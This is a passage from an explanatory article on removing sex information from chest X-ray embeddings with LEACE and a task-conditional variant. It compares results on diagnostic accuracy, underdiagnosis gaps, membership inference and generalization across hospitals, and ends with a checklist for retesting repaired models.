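He and colleagues therefore built an eraser that targets only the sex signal within each diagnosis. Task-Conditional LEACE, or TC-LEACE, finds the direction in which sick men differ from sick women and the direction in which healthy men differ from healthy women. It then removes both, using LEACE's formula with $P$ replaced by a projection onto them. In the drawing, both directions point straight up, and removing them gives the last column of the table. A linear reader can then infer sex only from the diagnosis. Fitting the eraser requires patients whose sex and diagnosis are known, but it can then be applied to new patients without knowing either.

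The researchers compared the two erasers in the chest-tube test described earlier, which used RAD-DINO embeddings with pneumothorax as the diagnosis. The table gives AUROCs. For the first two rows, they chose between a linear and a neural probe.

| What the probe predicts | Untouched | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
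| Chest tube, within each diagnosis, linear probe only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural probe | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

For linear probes, TC-LEACE kept most of the diagnostic accuracy that LEACE destroyed, and within each diagnosis it hid the presence of tubes about as well as LEACE did. It looks worse in the first row because it deliberately keeps the link between tubes and pneumothorax. Results for BiomedCLIP were similar, with TC-LEACE again avoiding about three quarters of the loss in linear-probe accuracy.

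A neural probe could still detect the tubes after either eraser. A linear probe could also still detect them in new patients, partly because few patients had a tube but no pneumothorax. The eraser had about 100 such images from which to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. When the researchers fitted and tested both erasers on the same embeddings, TC-LEACE reduced the linear probe to chance within each diagnosis, while LEACE left AUROCs of 0.56 and 0.53.

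TC-LEACE's advantage also depends on how strongly the two attributes are associated. Across 85 attribute pairs in celebrity photographs, it clearly reduced the loss only in the most strongly associated third.

A simpler method, which subtracts each group's average embedding, raised the neural probe's AUROC for tubes within each diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142 above the untouched embeddings. The earlier subtraction example shows how this can happen. Subtraction gave men and women with the same disease sign different numbers, which added the patient's sex to an embedding that had held only the sign. Subtraction is useful for testing dependence, but embeddings repaired this way are unsuitable for release when the association is strong.

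### What erasure does to error gaps and privacy

*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* tested whether erasure makes diagnoses fairer and makes it harder to tell whether a patient was in the training data. The study used LEACE to erase sex, race and age together from embeddings of CheXpert images. It then trained neural classifiers on the edited embeddings and compared how often ill patients in different groups were labeled "no finding".

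Before erasure, the underdiagnosis rate with BiomedCLIP was 16.7 percentage points higher for patients under 40 than for the largest age group. After erasure, it was 5.4 points higher. With RAD-DINO, the gap narrowed less, from 13.6 to 10.1 points. For patients aged 80 and over, the rate with BiomedCLIP went from 2.7 points below the largest group's to 3.5 points above it. The test AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.02. Gaps between men and women were near zero throughout, so the experiment can't show whether erasure narrows a sex gap.

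Kim and colleagues found no narrowing after removing patient attributes, but they compared AUROCs rather than underdiagnosis at a fixed cut-off. When all the scores in a group shift by the same amount, underdiagnosis changes but the group's AUROC does not. Making group averages more alike is likely to shift scores in this way, which would also explain why the gap for the oldest patients overshot.

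Erasing sex information did not protect against membership inference, an attempt to tell whether a particular patient was in the classifier's training data. The attack's AUROC stayed at 0.568 for a linear classifier on BiomedCLIP and went from 0.907 to 0.913 for a neural classifier on RAD-DINO. Using a simpler, linear classifier on the original RAD-DINO embeddings helped far more, lowering the attack's AUROC to 0.694 without reducing diagnostic performance.

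Erasure also left some demographic information in the RAD-DINO embeddings. Neural probes could still predict both sex and age from them, with an AUROC of 0.69 for age.

### Repairs at other hospitals

A repair that works on one hospital's patients may fail on another's. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* tested this with 3,456 chest X-ray classifiers trained on MIMIC-CXR. The repairs included resampling, adversarial removal of demographic information and a method that focuses on the worst-performing group. Several of them closed the error gaps between groups on new MIMIC-CXR patients, with little loss of AUROC.

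The study then tested the models on X-rays from other collections. Models that were more accurate on their original collection were also more accurate on the new ones, but fairness carried over much less reliably. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and sensitive attribute examined, models with smaller fairness gaps on the original collection tended to have larger gaps on the new ones. In three more, the link between the gaps was positive but weak.

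One model trained on CheXpert wrongly gave the "no finding" label to ill women and ill men at almost the same rate when tested on CheXpert. When it was tested on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a different hospital, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, making it 3.2 points higher for women. The similar rates on CheXpert did not predict this gap.

When developers can't test a model on outside data, the study suggests choosing the one whose embedding reveals least about the sensitive attribute. Averaged over 42 combinations of outside dataset, attribute and diagnosis, this choice gave smaller gaps than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the developers' own data. An adversarial method that removes demographic information gave the smallest gaps of all. The reported p-values, as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, exaggerate the certainty because they come from comparing resampled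 averages from the same five outside datasets. The models were also ordinary classifiers trained on labels, not contrastive image-text models. Still, these results are the best reason to reduce the encoding of a sensitive attribute even when the diagnosis does not appear to depend on it.

### When to declare sex instead of hiding it

Removing sex information makes sense if the link between sex and the diagnosis comes from how patients were recruited, or if revealing a patient's sex would itself do harm. If the disease is more common in one sex where the hospital will use the model, giving the model sex as an explicit input is usually better. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* likewise argues that when an attribute has a causal effect, a model's reliance on it should match that effect, and gives breast cancer as the example. The paper did not test models that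 take sex as an input.

A hospital can see and change a declared input. Suppose a scan doubles the odds of disease, according to a classifier trained on the balanced cohort. The hospital takes the odds for patients of the same sex from its own records and doubles them. With the disease rates of the example cohort, this gives the 82% for a man and 46% for a woman calculated earlier. If half of each sex is ill, both get 67%. For a patient whose recorded sex is missing or a poor guide to anatomy, a doctor can use other odds. The hospital can't see or adjust the rates this way when the encoder has absorbed them from its training data.

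If the classifier has already learned the odds for each sex, multiplying by them counts sex twice. With the original 70:30 cohort, a classifier that recognizes sex from the scan would already give 82% for the man and 46% for the woman. Multiplying by the odds again would change these to 92% and 27%. Declaring sex therefore works best together with balanced training.

Sometimes a direct measurement makes sex unnecessary, as head size does when a model judges the volume of the hippocampus.

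### Retesting after a repair

The eraser, the probes and the final test each need their own patients. On the patients used to fit LEACE, a fully trained linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for sex, whatever remains for other patients. The auditor should run these tests on both the original and the repaired model:

1. **Nonlinear probes.** Train a small neural network to predict sex. A linear probe mostly confirms that a linear eraser did what its formula promises.
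2. **Probes within each diagnosis.** Report the AUROC for sex among the sick and among the healthy, as well as the conditional AUROC. A low overall AUROC is no evidence that the repair worked.
3. **Diagnostic accuracy within each sex.** Compare the AUROC for disease among men and among women with the values before the repair. If it falls for either sex, the repair has probably removed signs of disease. A further test on a group with equal disease rates shows whether the diagnosis still depends on sex.
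4. **Error gaps.** Set the cut-off again on validation patients, because the repair may have shifted the scores, then compare missed diagnoses, false alarms and calibration for men and women.
5. **An outside hospital.** Repeat the accuracy and error tests there, first with the original cut-off. If a gap appears, compare how much each sex's error rate changed from the home hospital, and check whether disease rates, equipment or the severity of cases differ.
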